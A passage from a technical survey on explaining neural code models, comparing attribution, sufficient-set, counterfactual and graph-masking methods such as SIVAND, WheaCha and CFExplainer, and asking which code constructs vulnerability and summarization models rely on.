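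Occlusion gives both calls in the either-detector a score of 0, because removing one leaves the other, which keeps the output at 1. In the both-detector, removing either call lowers the output to 0, so both score 1. Shapley values average each call's contribution over the two orders in which the calls can be added. In the either-detector, the first call added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing, so each call gets 1/2. In the both-detector, the first changes nothing and the second raises the output, so each call again gets 1/2. The Shapley values are therefore the same for the two detectors, even though a developer must replace both calls to clear the either-detector's warning and only one to clear the both-detector's.

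LIME's scores don't distinguish the two detectors either. If LIME fits its linear model to the four possible variants with equal weight, every call gets a coefficient of 1/2 in both cases, and only the constant term differs (1/4 and −1/4). The detectors differ in the interaction between the calls, which a list of scores for single calls cannot represent. This interaction, v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅), is −1 for the either-detector and +1 for the both-detector.

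### Sufficient sets and counterfactual explanations

Let P be the set of statements in a function and f(S) the label that the detector gives when only the statements in S remain. A sufficient set is a subset S with

f(S) = f(P)

The whole function is always a sufficient set, so only small sufficient sets are informative. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any part of it changes the label, and smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer statements. A function can have a minimal set of four statements and a different sufficient set of two, so a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest.

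A counterfactual explanation is a smallest change that reverses the label. For an input x and a measure of distance d, it is the altered input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The distance might count edited tokens, deleted statements or removed graph edges. If deleting statements is the only permitted edit, the task is to find the smallest set of statements R whose removal from the function P changes the prediction, so that f(P \ R) ≠ f(P).

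| | Either-detector | Both-detector |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion score of each call | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each call | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Smallest sufficient sets | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |
| Smallest deletions that reverse the label | {A, B} | {A} and {B} |

The last two rows mirror each other. Either row distinguishes the detectors, and either one also tells the developer how many calls to replace.

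Both definitions work better for "vulnerable" predictions than for "safe" ones. A detector will probably label an empty function safe, in which case the empty set is sufficient for a "safe" prediction and explains nothing. A search that only deletes statements also can't find the natural repair for `set_name`, which is to insert a length check, even though the general definition of a counterfactual allows insertions.

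### Delta debugging, step by step

Delta debugging avoids trying every subset of the statements. Zeller and Hildebrandt published it in 2002 for shrinking an input that makes a program fail. To explain a detector, one replaces "the program still fails" with "the prediction stays the same". The search then runs as follows:

1. Split the code into n pieces, starting with n = 2.
2. If one piece alone keeps the prediction, throw away the rest and start again on that piece with n = 2.
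3. If not, try the code with one piece missing. If the prediction holds, make the cut permanent, lower n by one (but not below two) and repeat.
4. If no cut works, double n, up to the number of units in the code. Stop when every piece is a single unit and nothing more can go.

In `set_name`, suppose the signature stays and the units are lines 2 to 5. The probabilities below are invented, like the earlier ones for this function. The full function has p = 0.90, and the label changes if p falls below 0.5.

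| Pieces | Body lines kept | p | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 0.45 | label changes |
| 2 | 4 and 5 | 0.35 | label changes |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4 or 5 alone | 0.20, 0.42, 0.22, 0.25 | label changes each time |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0.88 | label holds, so line 2 goes |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | 0.62 | label holds, so line 4 goes |
| 2 | 3 or 5 alone | already tried | stop |

The search needs eight variants and returns this:

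```c
void set_name(struct user *u, const char *src) {
    if (u == NULL) return;
    log_event("name set", n); }
```

The reduced function has no `strcpy` call and so no overflow, yet the detector still labels it vulnerable. The function also uses `n` without declaring it, so it parses but does not compile. During the search, p fell from 0.90 to 0.62, so the two remaining lines account for the decision but not for all of the detector's confidence.

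The result is minimal, meaning that removing any single unit would change the prediction, but it may not be the smallest sufficient set or the only one. With the either-detector, delta debugging returns whichever call it tries first. A developer who sees only call A might replace it and expect the warning to disappear, but call B would still trigger it.

### What the reductions leave behind

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification*, used a tool called SIVAND to apply delta debugging to neural models of code on two tasks. In method naming, Code2Vec and Code2Seq predict a Java method's name from its body. In variable misuse, a recurrent network and a transformer find where a programmer used the wrong variable in a Python function and identify the right one. Variable misuse is closer to vulnerability detection than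 method naming is.

SIVAND removed on average 62% and 61% of the removable tokens for the two naming models, and 94% and 89% for the recurrent network and the transformer. For the last two models, the search had to keep every occurrence of a variable, because the model's answer is a pointer to one of them, so the percentages cover only the other tokens. These two models needed almost nothing besides the variable names and a little syntax.

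One example is an Android method that Code2Vec correctly named `onCreate`. A programmer could recognise it from its parameter, its call to set up the screen, or its call to the parent class's method of the same name. SIVAND reduced it, character by character, to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate ();}`, and the model still predicted the name with a score of 0.79. The reduction removed all the Android-specific code and the word `super`, which marks the call to the parent class. The score dropped to 0.46 at one intermediate step and later rose to 0.86. Because a cut can raise the model's confidence, it is risky to infer the importance of parts from the order in which they disappear.

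Even a small set of statements can contain a sensible reason for a prediction. In one Python function, the programmer had passed `mtime` to a call that should have received `name`. The reduced code for the recurrent network kept the faulty call, where `mtime` looks out of place. The reduced code for the transformer kept the next line, which assigns `mtime` after the variable is first used. A programmer might suspect the bug for either reason. Rabin and colleagues still call such patterns shortcuts, because the models needed so little of the surrounding function.

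The size of the surviving set is also a poor guide to whether the prediction is right. Averaged over all four models, SIVAND removed 62.9% of the tokens from programs the models predicted correctly and 64.8% from those they predicted wrongly. The surviving tokens overlapped with those that received the most attention by 64% for Code2Vec, 73% for Code2Seq and 86% for the transformer. Some overlap is likely by chance when the reduced program keeps a large share of the original.

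Plain delta debugging spends most of its steps on invalid code. For method naming, SIVAND tried about 350 candidates per method, and only about 37 were valid Java. Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022), in *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, therefore replaced delta debugging with Perses, which parses the program and removes whole subtrees of the syntax tree only where the remaining code is still grammatical. Because one deletion can make another possible, Perses repeats the process until it can remove no more nodes. Compared with delta debugging on the same two naming models, it removed 20% more tokens, used 70% fewer steps and took half the time. For methods of around 100 lines, the average time fell from about 17 minutes to 8.

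In the 2022 study, Rabin and colleagues also looked for patterns across predictions of the same label. For each of the ten most frequent method names, they collected the tokens that survived in at least half of the reduced programs. For `main`, the tokens shared by both models were `void`, `String` and `args`, all part of the standard signature. For `init`, Code2Seq's only such token was `void`, and for `get` it had none. A model can evidently predict a label correctly even when no single token appears in most of the reduced programs for that label.

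One test of whether the surviving tokens mattered was to rename variables one at a time, which does not change a program's behaviour. In the original methods, renaming changed 11% to 14% of predictions. The share was 15% to 38% when only variables on the list of common tokens were renamed, and it reached 65% in the reduced programs. The 65% is partly a result of the reduction itself, because a program cut down to the tokens needed for the prediction has no others to compensate for a change.

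The choice of unit also affects the explanation. Code2Seq predicted `main` for a short method whose body calls `Main.main(args)`. Removing single characters left a fragment that still contained `Main`. Removing tokens left the parameter `args` and some punctuation. Perses left `void f(String args) { }`, a signature with an empty body. Each fragment is enough for the prediction, but the first suggests that it depends on a name in the body, the second on a parameter, and the third on the signature. This is a real model with the same problem as the either-detector, since someone who ran only one of the reductions would have no sign that the other fragments existed.

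### Requiring the statements to be necessary as well

Wang, Wang and Wang object that a sufficient set may have nothing to do with the prediction on the full program. Their example in *WheaCha* (2021) is a Java method that adds an item to a list and then logs the text "Add item;". The graph network seq-GNN correctly names the method `addItem`. It predicts the same name from the logging statement alone, presumably because of the words in the message. But deleting that statement from the full method barely changes the model's probabilities, so the prediction doesn't depend on it.

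WheaCha divides a program into "wheat", the features that define the prediction, and "chaff", the rest. Wang and colleagues define the wheat as a set W that meets four conditions:

- W is part of the program: its tokens occur in P in the same order.
- W is sufficient: f(W) = f(P).
- W is necessary: f(P \ W) ≠ f(P).
- W is the smallest set of tokens that meets the other three conditions.

In the example, the wheat is `mItems.add()`. The model predicts `addItem` from this statement alone, and without it predicts `retQueue`, the name of another call in the method.

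Delta debugging does badly at finding the smallest set of statements that decides a prediction because models of code are not monotone, meaning that adding code to a sufficient fragment can change the prediction. In one example, the search reduced a method to `size()`, `return` and `mItems.add(position)`, then got stuck because removing any one of the superfluous parts changed the label. `mItems.add()` alone would have restored the original label.

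HuoYan, the tool that implements WheaCha, searches from small sets of statements to large ones. Its first phase, Reduce, tests each statement on its own for sufficiency and necessity, then every pair, then every set of three, and stops at the first size where a set passes both tests. In principle the number of combinations grows exponentially, but for more than a million programs the search never needed more than three statements. The second phase, Mutate, trims the remaining statements by deleting parts of them. When the tool can't delete a name, it tries replacing it with a word that wasn't in the model's training data. If the prediction stays the same, it depends on the grammatical structure around the name, not on the name itself.

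Wang and colleagues ran HuoYan on four models. Code2vec and seq-GNN predicted method names, GGNN (a gated graph network) checked C# code for variable misuse, and CodeBERT generated documentation for Java methods. The table gives the average size of the wheat and the share of it that consisted of bare identifiers. Where a model was tested on three datasets, the table gives the range.

| Model | Tokens found by HuoYan | Tokens found by delta debugging | Identifiers only |
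|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 8.5–9.9 | 14.2–17.1 | 50–59% |
| seq-GNN | 5.7–6.8 | 10.0–14.8 | 64–78% |
| GGNN | 6.8 | 14.2 | 53% |
| CodeBERT | 6.8 | 13.6 | 49% |

Most of the remaining wheat contained some syntax, such as a call or a loop condition. The two graph networks also receive edges that describe data flow and similar relations, but these were essential in fewer than 3% of cases. Wang and colleagues used brute force to search for a smaller set in each of 79,208 programs and found none. The search took almost three months.

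They also tested whether attribution methods find the same features. For CodeBERT, the top tenth of tokens ranked by attention contained all the wheat in 42% of programs, compared with 6% each for Integrated Gradients and SHAP. This favours attention if one accepts wheat as the standard. But gradient and Shapley methods measure something different, as the researchers acknowledge, so the mismatch doesn't prove that their scores are wrong.

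If the set must be necessary as well as sufficient, the two toy detectors give the same answer. With the either-detector, {A} is sufficient but not necessary, because B keeps the output at 1, so the smallest set that meets both conditions is {A, B}. The both-detector also gives {A, B}. WheaCha's definition therefore excludes irrelevant fragments like the logging statement, but like Shapley values it does not distinguish "either" from "both". Reporting the sufficient sets and the counterfactual deletions separately preserves the distinction.

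Neither SIVAND's experiments nor WheaCha's covered vulnerability or clone detection. Suneja and colleagues did reduce code that detectors had labelled vulnerable and checked whether the flaw survived, to test whether the detectors relied on shortcuts. *Interpreting Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detector Predictions Based on Heuristic Searching* (Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses a heuristic search, which follows promising combinations without trying them all, to find the tokens behind a vulnerability detector's prediction. Searching over combinations can find tokens that act together. A method that tests tokens one at a time would give both calls in the either-detector a score of zero and might discard them before considering the pair. However, a heuristic search is not guaranteed to find the best combination.

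### Learning which edges of a graph to keep or remove

Detectors that take graphs as input allow an alternative to deleting edges one combination at a time, which is as slow as deleting statements. A graph network can process an edge at partial strength, so an explainer can give each edge a strength between 0 and 1 and adjust all the strengths at once by gradient descent.

Let A be the matrix that records which edges exist and M a matrix of adjustable numbers, one per edge. The masked graph is

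Ã = A ⊙ σ(M)

where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1 and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The detector's own parameters stay fixed.

GNNExplainer, a general tool for explaining graph networks, looks for a compact subgraph that preserves the prediction. Formally, it maximises the mutual information between the prediction and the subgraph, which means that knowing the subgraph should leave as little uncertainty as possible about the output. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, write the aim of this family of methods as

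maximise P(ŷ | G_S) over subgraphs G_S

where ŷ is the label that the detector gave to the full graph. The subgraph must be limited in size, since the full graph would otherwise be a perfect answer. The result approximates a sufficient set. The detector IVDetect, from Li (2021), in *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations*, uses the same objective, and its five top-ranked statements identified the vulnerable ones in 67% of cases.

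CFExplainer, which Chu and colleagues introduced, reverses the goal and looks for the smallest set of edges whose removal turns "vulnerable" into "safe". It minimises

L = α · P(ŷ | Ã) + (1 − α) · D(Ã, A)

The first term falls as the original label becomes less probable. The second, a cross-entropy, grows as the masked graph moves away from the original. The weight α balances the two terms, and its best value ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 depending on the detector. After 800 rounds of adjustment for each function, CFExplainer takes the eight edges with the lowest mask values as its explanation. It then tries removing every combination of those eight edges, at most 255, and lists the combinations that reverse the label. This gives a developer several alternative counterfactuals, which are needed for the both-detector.

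Chu and colleagues describe the setting as black-box, with access only to the detector's output probabilities. But adjusting the mask by gradient descent seems to require derivatives computed through the detector, so the method applies to fewer detectors than delta debugging, which needs only the predicted label.

The CFExplainer paper tested its method and six other explainers on functions from BigVul, represented as dependence graphs. The detectors were four graph networks with accuracies of 71% to 72%, and the explainers were run only on vulnerable functions that the detectors had caught. An explanation counted as correct if it included at least one statement that the security fix had deleted or modified.

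| Detector | GNNExplainer | CFExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.1% | 61.2% |
| GGNN | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| GIN | 53.4% | 60.1% |
| GraphConv | 53.1% | 53.8% |

The advantage is clear for one detector and small or absent for the others. The criterion is also lenient, because eight edges can touch up to sixteen statements. On average, the fix had changed only 13% to 14% of the statements in CFExplainer's explanations.

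A separate test measured how often removing the explanation reversed the detector's label. CFExplainer scored highest on all four detectors, as expected, because it optimises for reversing the label and GNNExplainer does not. The result still shows that a prediction often doesn't depend on the subgraph chosen to preserve it, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' logging example.

Chu and colleagues also show a case from tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Its code copied a name into a temporary buffer and could leave the copy without the zero byte that marks its end. CFExplainer's smallest perturbation pointed to the statement responsible for that zero byte, while two of the other explainers missed the faulty statements altogether. The perturbation does not repair the code, though, because removing an edge from a dependence graph leaves both of its statements in place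 and only hides the link between them from the detector. In `set_name`, one could remove the data link from the length measurement in line 2 to the logging call in line 5, but a programmer would have to change one of those lines to remove the link from the code itself.

### Do the detector's answers on fragments count?

Like occlusion, all of these searches depend on the detector's predictions on unnatural inputs. Nobody writes functions like the two-line remnant of `set_name`, and a graph with edges at partial strength doesn't correspond to any program. The detector's label for such an input may reflect how the network extrapolates rather than how it classifies ordinary code.

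The objection is stronger for vulnerability detectors than for the naming models in most of these experiments. A naming model chooses among a huge number of names, so if it still predicts `onCreate` for a scrap of code, the scrap very likely contains the reason for the prediction. A vulnerability detector has only two labels and must assign one of them to any input, including nonsense. If it tends to label strange fragments vulnerable, delta debugging will keep removing code and return a tiny set that doesn't explain the original prediction. A simple check is to run the detector on random fragments of safe functions, each as long as the returned set, and count how many it labels vulnerable.

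Syntax-guided reduction guarantees that a parser will accept every candidate, so it works with detectors that need a syntax tree. It rules out the most obviously unusual candidates, those that do not parse, but grammatical code can still be very unusual. For example, `void f(String args) { }` is valid Java, though few methods in a training set have an empty body.

Wang and colleagues addressed the problem by retraining the models. They generated fragments like those in HuoYan's searches and asked 458 students and 84 professional developers whether the source program's label fit each fragment. Two people judged each fragment. If both accepted the label, the fragment kept it; otherwise it received a new one. After the models were retrained with these fragments included, HuoYan found the same wheat in 92.5% to 97.3% of programs. SIVAND's reductions were much less stable, with 38% to 46% unchanged.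 This is the best evidence that fragments can reveal what a model does with whole programs. It isn't conclusive, because the added data taught the models to link many fragments of this kind to the original labels, which may account for some of the agreement.

A third reply is to replace code instead of deleting it. A model pre-trained to fill in masked tokens, such as CodeBERT, can propose a replacement that fits the surrounding code. In `set_name`, it might turn the null check into a different comparison, so the function still resembles ordinary C. Chu and colleagues note that Cito and others had already searched for counterfactuals in the text of code in 2022. Replacement makes the input more natural but the result harder to interpret, because a changed label may be due to removing the old condition or adding the new one. Trying several replacements for the same statement helps to distinguish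 these causes.

Researchers can also choose a feature first and then edit it. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) uses a framework called VIPer to make such edits and record how five vulnerability detectors respond. About 84% of the edits that should have changed a prediction did not. This method can rule out a feature that researchers have already thought of, but finding the one that decided the label still requires a search.

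## Which kinds of statement carry the most weight: conditionals, loops, calls or signatures?

A ranking of constructs describes what a model relies on across many functions, whereas delta debugging and the other searches explain one prediction at a time. Signatures and names come at or near the top of most rankings, but conditionals and loops have no consistent place. Only one of the rankings comes from a neural model that classifies vulnerabilities, and none comes from a clone detector. The other models search for, summarise, translate or repair code, or predict its next token.

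### Masking 40 constructs in a vulnerability classifier

The fullest ranking comes from a 2024 study of a graph model that predicts the CWE type of a piece of code. The researchers ranked 40 constructs for each of 20 types, using three datasets. They took 514 Java methods from Juliet, the artificial test suite, and 2,740 from the OWASP Benchmark, which is partly artificial. They also used about 87,000 real C and C++ functions from Draper, whose labels come from static analysers (tools that look for flaws without running the code).

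A parser first turns each method into a syntax tree. For each token, the researchers collect the tokens connected to it by a short path through the tree. For example, in the declaration of a string called `data`, one path runs from `String` up to the declaration node and down to `data`. A one-layer graph network combines these neighbours into a vector of 128 numbers for each token, and a convolutional network predicts the CWE type from the vectors.

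To mask a construct, the researchers remove it from all these paths. If they mask declarations, `String` is no longer a neighbour of `data`, so the vector for `data` changes even though the declaration is still in the code. A high score for conditionals therefore means that the prediction depends on links between tokens that run through conditional nodes. Occlusion would instead measure the effect of removing the whole `if` statement.

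The final score is an average of two methods. One is SHAP. The other, Mean-Centroid PredDiff, starts from the change in the log-odds of the predicted class when a construct is masked:

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p′ / (1 − p′))

Here p is the probability with the construct and p′ the probability without it. A fall from 0.90 to 0.50 gives a difference of about 2.2. The method repeats this comparison over the whole dataset and plots each sample as a point in two dimensions. The construct's score is the slope of the line from the origin to the centre of the cluster. This score describes the construct's weight across the dataset, not in any single function.

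The researchers also sorted the 40 constructs into nine broad categories. Statements, parts of statements, names and parameters ranked consistently high in 16 of the 20 CWE types. Specifiers and classes ranked low. Declarations and operators also ranked high for operating-system command injection (CWE-78), cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and SQL injection (CWE-89). The "statements" category groups conditionals with loops, so we can't tell much about either from these results.

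The finer ranking is more informative for two kinds of path traversal, a weakness that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended directory. In the study's examples, the CWE-23 program opens `new File(root + data)`, where `data` comes from the user, and the CWE-36 program opens `new File(data)`. Names and `if` were the top two for both types. Arguments, argument lists and operators ranked higher for CWE-23 than for CWE-36, which fits the extra argument and the plus sign in the CWE-23 code.

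This is the best evidence that conditionals can matter a great deal to a vulnerability model, but it is narrow. Both examples come from Juliet, so `if` may rank high because of how Juliet's creators built the cases. The model's task was also to tell one weakness from another, and a construct that helps distinguish path traversal from SQL injection may not help decide whether a function is vulnerable.

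### Checking the ranking against expert opinion

The researchers checked the rankings against the CWE tree, in which experts place related weaknesses under a common parent. They measured the distance between the construct rankings of each pair of CWE types, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for completely different ones. If the rankings are meaningful, a type's nearest neighbours should be its siblings in the tree.

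The nearest neighbour was a sibling for about 78% of types, and at least one of the nearest five was a sibling for 89%. Mean average precision, which also accounts for how high each sibling ranks, was about 0.70. CWE-23 scored lower because its siblings, CWE-22 and CWE-36, ranked first and fourteenth. The usual formula gives it an average precision of (1/1 + 2/14) / 2, or 0.57.

These figures are well above chance. If the order were random, a type with two siblings among the 19 others would have one of them in first place about 11% of the time. The agreement is good evidence that related weaknesses produce similar rankings, but it can't validate the order of the constructs within those rankings, such as conditionals above loops. Swapping the labels "conditional" and "loop" in all 20 rankings would leave every distance between two rankings unchanged, and so the 78% would stay the same.

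Some of the similarity may also come from the datasets. Draper shares no CWE types with the two Java collections, so its types differ from theirs in programming language and origin as well as in the weakness. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't test whether the same type yields the same ranking across datasets.

### Rankings by attention

*Diet Code Is Healthy* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ranks 21 types of Java statement by how much attention each receives in pre-trained CodeBERT. The statements come from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions paired with descriptions. The study averages each token's attention over all layers and heads, then averages over the tokens of a statement, giving more weight to tokens that attract attention throughout the collection.

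Average scores ranged from 0.00411 for method signatures to 0.00232 for `case` labels. Return statements, arithmetic and calls scored high, while `for` and `while` scored low. In an example method, declarations that only set a variable to null also scored low. Results for Python were similar, with signatures highest by a wide margin at 0.00686 and `break` and `continue` lowest.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that CodeBERT learns the text of programs well but is limited in learning their structure. The attention scores are weak support for this, because a token's attention weight can differ a lot from its influence on the output. A signature also always opens the function, so an average over signatures can't separate the effect of their content from that of their position. Finally, the model had not been fine-tuned for any task, so it made no task predictions that the statements could influence.

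DietCode, the tool that came out of this work, uses the attention scores to shorten code. It chooses the set of statements with the most attention that roughly fits a length limit, then drops the tokens with the least attention until the code fits exactly. The test was code search, in which a model must find the function that matches a description. The measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the first correct answer.

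| Code given to CodeBERT | MRR, Java | MRR, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 60% of tokens, chosen by attention | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 60% of tokens, chosen at random | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 60% of tokens, the most frequent ones | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Attention picked out useful code better than chance, though only slightly in Python. However, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on the shortened code, so the test measures how much of the information needed for code search survives the cut, not which statements a model trained on full code relies on. They found a similar advantage for attention in code summarization. Neither task is vulnerability or clone detection, and the researchers warn that code search and summarization depend heavily on the literal wording of the code and that the method may not carry over to other tasks.

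In *LEANCODE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) rank the same 21 types but argue that a pre-trained model's attention doesn't reflect what matters for a particular task. For summarization, they instead score each input token by the highest attention the decoder gives it while generating the summary. Signatures again came first, with 5.91, and returns second, with 4.76, but the order below them changed. `for` came joint fifth with 2.99, calls eighth with 2.80, `if` twelfth with 2.50 and `while` joint fifteenth with 2.41. Arithmetic, which DietCode's measure ranked among the highest, fell to eighteenth.

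Most of these gaps are small compared with the variation within each type. The reported variances imply standard deviations of about 2.6 for `for` and 2.4 for `if`, while their averages differ by only 0.5. Knowing whether a token is in a loop header or a condition therefore does little to predict how much attention it gets. For code search, Wang, Ding and colleagues used the attention of the summary marker, which is closer to how a CodeBERT detector works. Tokens tended to score high in signatures, calls and returned variables and low in conditions, but the researchers don't give a score for each statement type.

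### The task changes the order

Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022), in *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, compared attention across tasks. They fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model whose pre-training also uses data flow, to write documentation, to translate Java into C# and to turn buggy Java into fixed Java. They sorted the input tokens into seven types, added up the decoder's attention to each type, divided by the number of tokens of that type, and scaled the results to add up to 100%. The figures for CodeBERT were:

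| Token type | Documentation (Java) | Translation | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the method | 39.4% | 21.4% | 22.0% |
| Input variables | 13.9% | 9.6% | 16.6% |
| Names of called methods | 10.5% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Local variables | 10.0% | 11.4% | 17.9% |
| Type names | 13.1% | 20.7% | 9.8% |
| Language keywords | 5.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Everything else | 7.5% | 6.3% | 5.6% |

The method's name carries the most weight when the model has to describe the method. Its share reached 54% with Python documentation and GraphCodeBERT. In translation, the names of called methods carry more weight than the method's own name. In bug fixing, the closest of the three tasks to vulnerability detection, the method's name, calls and variables carry nearly equal weight. A ranking from a code summarization model is therefore a poor guide to what a vulnerability detector uses, even if both models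 start from the same pre-trained CodeBERT.

Keywords stay between about 6% and 8% in every task, but this figure doesn't isolate the weight of conditionals and loops. The keyword category includes `public`, `return`, `null` and `import` as well as `if`, `for` and `while`, and it leaves out the variables and calls inside a condition. In line 3 of `set_name`, only `if` and `return` would certainly count as keywords, and the pointer being tested would count as an input variable.

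### How frequency distorts a ranking

A construct that occurs often has more chances to affect the output. The paper that ranks 40 constructs describes no correction for this. In the path from `String` to `data`, a name node occurs twice and a declaration node once, so masking names disturbs more of the model's input. The function `set_name` contains 16 names, one conditional and no loops. If every link in its syntax tree mattered equally, names would still rank far above conditionals. The high rank of names, statements and parts of statements in 16 CWE types could partly reflect how common they are.

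Dividing attention scores by token frequency can reverse a ranking. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues' Java documentation task had 12,991 method-name tokens and 446,419 tokens in a catch-all category, mostly punctuation and constants. Method names receive 39% of the attention after this division, but multiplying the scores back by the token counts gives them roughly 7% of the total and the catch-all category about 47%.

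DietCode ranks statement types by their average scores, so frequency doesn't directly inflate the ranking. A signature scores 1.8 times as much as a `case` label on average, but Zhang and colleagues counted 11,755 signatures and only 577 `case` labels, so signatures score about 36 times as much in total. The averages are less reliable for rare types, such as `while` loops (459 in the sample) and `continue` statements (142), than for common ones such as `if` conditions (11,646).

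A fairer test is to remove a construct and compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same amount of code at random. *Natural Is the Best* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the figures for this comparison but doesn't make it. The researchers considered attention unreliable because it depends on the model and its training data, so they deleted one category of tokens at a time from the training and test code, retrained the models and measured the drop in performance. In a separate experiment, they deleted between 10% and 50% of tokens at random. For CodeBERT on code search, the results of the two experiments compare as follows.

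| Deleted category | Share of all tokens | Fall in MRR | Fall after random deletion of a similar share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 16.0% | 12.7% | 5.0–6.6% |
| Identifiers | 15.5% | 12.5% | 5.0–6.6% |
| Calls | 37.5% | 8.2% | 10.1–12.8% |
| Control structures | 11.9% | 3.8% | 5.0–6.6% |
| Symbols | 51.4% | 2.8% | 17.8% |

Removing calls hurts performance more than twice as much as removing control structures, but calls contain three times as many tokens, so control structures matter more per token. Both matter less than randomly chosen code of the same size, whereas signatures and identifiers matter about twice as much as random code. The advantage of signatures on this task therefore doesn't come from their length. This makes sense because a function's name and parameters often share words with its description.

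Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that signatures matter most for every model, followed by identifiers, then control structures and calls about equally, then symbols. The random baseline makes this ranking less clear. With CodeT5, deleting control structures cut the MRR by 2.5%, which is within the range for random deletion of a similar share (1.6–3.1%). The task makes a bigger difference, because a summary rarely needs to mention a null check, whereas a length check decides whether `set_name` is safe. When CodeBERT wrote summaries, deleting all control structures lowered its score by only 0.05%, while deleting the signatures lowered it by 14.6%.

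### Function size as a hidden cause

Longer functions tend to contain more conditionals, loops and calls. If vulnerable functions are also longer in a dataset, a model can appear to rely on control structures when it is responding to length.

*Kodo gavybos pagrindu išvestų požymių tyrimas programinės įrangos pažeidžiamumų aptikimui* (Bertašiūtė and Slotkienė, 2026), a Lithuanian study of features for vulnerability detection, trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees, not a neural network) for each of 16 CWE types. The inputs were features of 25,951 C and C++ functions from Juliet, such as the number of control structures. The study then measured permutation importance, the loss in performance when a feature's values are shuffled among the functions. The numbers of literals, syntax-tree nodes and control structures were important for most types.

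When the researchers removed the features that describe size, overall accuracy fell from 97.2% to 80.1%, but the loss varied widely by weakness. For heap-based buffer overflows (CWE-122), the chance that the model would score a vulnerable function above a safe one fell from 0.92 to 0.41, which is worse than guessing, while for command injection (CWE-78) it stayed above 0.99. So a count of control structures may be important for some weaknesses mainly because it rises with length. The number of calls to sensitive functions was essential for injection flaws but had no diagnostic value for memory management errors.

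Palacio, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, try to remove such hidden causes statistically. Their method, docode, sorts Java tokens into ten categories, including conditionals and loops, and measures how well a model predicts the next token in each. In one experiment they compared buggy methods with their fixed versions. To estimate the effect of a treatment T (here, buggy or fixed) on the model's performance Y, docode controls for properties z of the method, such as its length and its number of loops:

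p(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z p(Y | t, z) · p(z)

The notation do(T = t) means somebody sets the treatment to t, as in an experiment, rather than just observing it. The formula compares buggy and fixed methods that have the same properties, then averages the results, weighted by how common those properties are.

For a transformer with six layers, the prediction errors on buggy and fixed code differed clearly, with a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.67 (0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap), but the estimated causal effect was only −0.0002. The category results followed the same pattern, with a distance of 0.18 and an effect of −0.000008 for conditionals, and a distance of 0.32 and an effect of 0.00002 for loops. The number of word fragments in a method, by contrast, had a correlation of about 0.87 with the error.

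Palacio and colleagues call the original associations spurious and attribute them mainly to method size. This is plausible, but comparing the distance with the effect overstates the case, because the two numbers have different units. The distance measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart, and the effect measures how far apart their averages are. Two narrow distributions can have nearly equal averages and still barely overlap. The experiment also tests whether bugs affect how well a model predicts a conditional, whereas the question about detectors is whether a conditional affects a prediction about the rest of the code. The experiment is useful here as a warning to control for size.

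### Conditionals and loops

The five rankings of constructs or token types differ in model, task and measure all at once.

| Source | Model and task | Measure | Conditionals and loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-construct study | Graph network, CWE type | Masking with SHAP and Mean-Centroid PredDiff | `if` in the top two for CWE-23 and CWE-36 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pre-trained CodeBERT, no task | Attention between tokens | `for`, `while` and `case` low |
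| Wang, Ding and colleagues | Summarization | Attention from the decoder | `for` joint 5th, `if` 12th, `while` joint 15th of 21 |
| Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues | CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, three tasks | Attention from the decoder, per token | All keywords together, 6–8% |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | CodeBERT and CodeT5, search and summarization | Deletion and retraining | All control structures together, about level with calls |

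`if` does well in the first row of the table and poorly in the third. The graph network, the vulnerability task, the masking or the artificial code could explain the difference, and the table doesn't show which. The last two rows don't distinguish conditionals from loops either, because Wang, Li and colleagues deleted `if`, `for`, `while`, `switch`, `try` and `catch` together. These studies therefore don't directly support the claim that detectors rely more on conditionals than on loops, or the reverse.

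Low scores for control structures may also understate their importance, because neither the deletion experiment nor the attention rankings account for a condition's role in deciding whether other statements run. The deletion experiment removed the keyword and its condition but left the body in place, and the attention rankings score a loop's header separately from the statements inside it. A graph detector receives the relationship between a condition and the statements it controls as an edge. In *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (2025), a detector did best when its input also distinguished syntax, control-flow and data-flow edges. Its F1 score was 41.4% without the edge types and 27.0% with only token and type information. These results suggest that relationships between statements help, but the experiment compares whole groups of features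 and doesn't isolate the edges that come from conditionals.

None of these studies ran a direct test on a vulnerability or clone detector. Such a test would delete one conditional, loop, call or signature at a time from real functions, using the same trained detector throughout. It would compare each change in p with the change after deleting other code of the same length from the same function. This would hold the model and task fixed and correct for how often each kind of statement occurs and how long it is.

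## Do vulnerability detectors rely on the vulnerable lines?

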